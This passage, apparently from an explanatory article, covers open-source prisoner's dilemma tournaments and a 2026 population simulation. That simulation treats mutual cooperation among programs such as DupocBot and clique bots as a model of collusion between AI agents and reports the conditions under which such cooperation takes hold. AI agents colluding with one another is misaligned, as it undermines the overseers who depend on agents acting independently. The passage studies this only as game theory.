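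These rates don't show that similarity produced the cooperation, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and playing tit for tat if the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored the code and played tit for tat would have cooperated every time. Of the 58 defections in 400 moves, all but one came in the first round or after a round with a defection, as one would also expect from programs that react to past moves. The result doesn't establish an equilibrium, because the researchers didn't test whether a player could have gained by submitting a different program.

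### Simulated populations in 2026

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that play the one-shot game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They treat mutual cooperation in it as a model of collusion between AI agents. Their main library contains eight programs, three of which come from the 2013 tournament:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
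| TitForTatBot | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot |
| DupocBot | if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect |

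DupocBot is a version of FairBot with a limited proof search. Researchers drew 1,000 starting populations at random and let each program's share change continuously at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. All of them reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

DupocBot survived in every run. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived too, because these three programs all cooperate with one another and so earn the same payoff. But CooperateBot can't become too common. If its share is c and the rest are DupocBot, a defector earns 3c, which is more than the residents' payoff of 2 once c exceeds two thirds. Clique programs would not let CooperateBot survive alongside them, since they defect against it.

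The result changed slightly when the researchers added two programs that each cooperate with all but one program. One cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot. In this library of ten programs, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation. Most of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

DupocBot had become as rare as a newcomer in those populations. Among programs that defect against it, it gains only when it meets its own copy, as a clique variant does. If its share is x, its advantage is 2x, and it needs roughly 1/(2x) units of time to become common. At a share of one in ten billion, it would need about five billion units, but the longest simulations lasted only one billion. When the researchers added two more proof-based programs, every population again reached full cooperation.

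The 95.9 percent figure comes from the main library under a different assumption. How DupocBot plays against DBot and EBot depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. The main results assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proofs it needs, so it defects. If it does find them, both pairs cooperate, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection at the end.

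The researchers also gave programs only partial information about their opponents. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one with which it would cooperate. Transparency was the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. When the required probability was 0.8 and programs with similar behaviour were hard to tell apart, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

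The clique program is not in any of the libraries that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, so these results concern programs that search for proofs or simulate their opponents. The definitions imply that it would defect against all eight programs in the main library and that, if the proof searches are long enough, they would treat it as they treat DefectBot. It would therefore earn what DefectBot earns, plus 2 whenever it met its copy. A few clique programs could not spread among DupocBots, nor a few DupocBots among clique programs, because the newcomers would get 0 against residents, who get 2 against each other.
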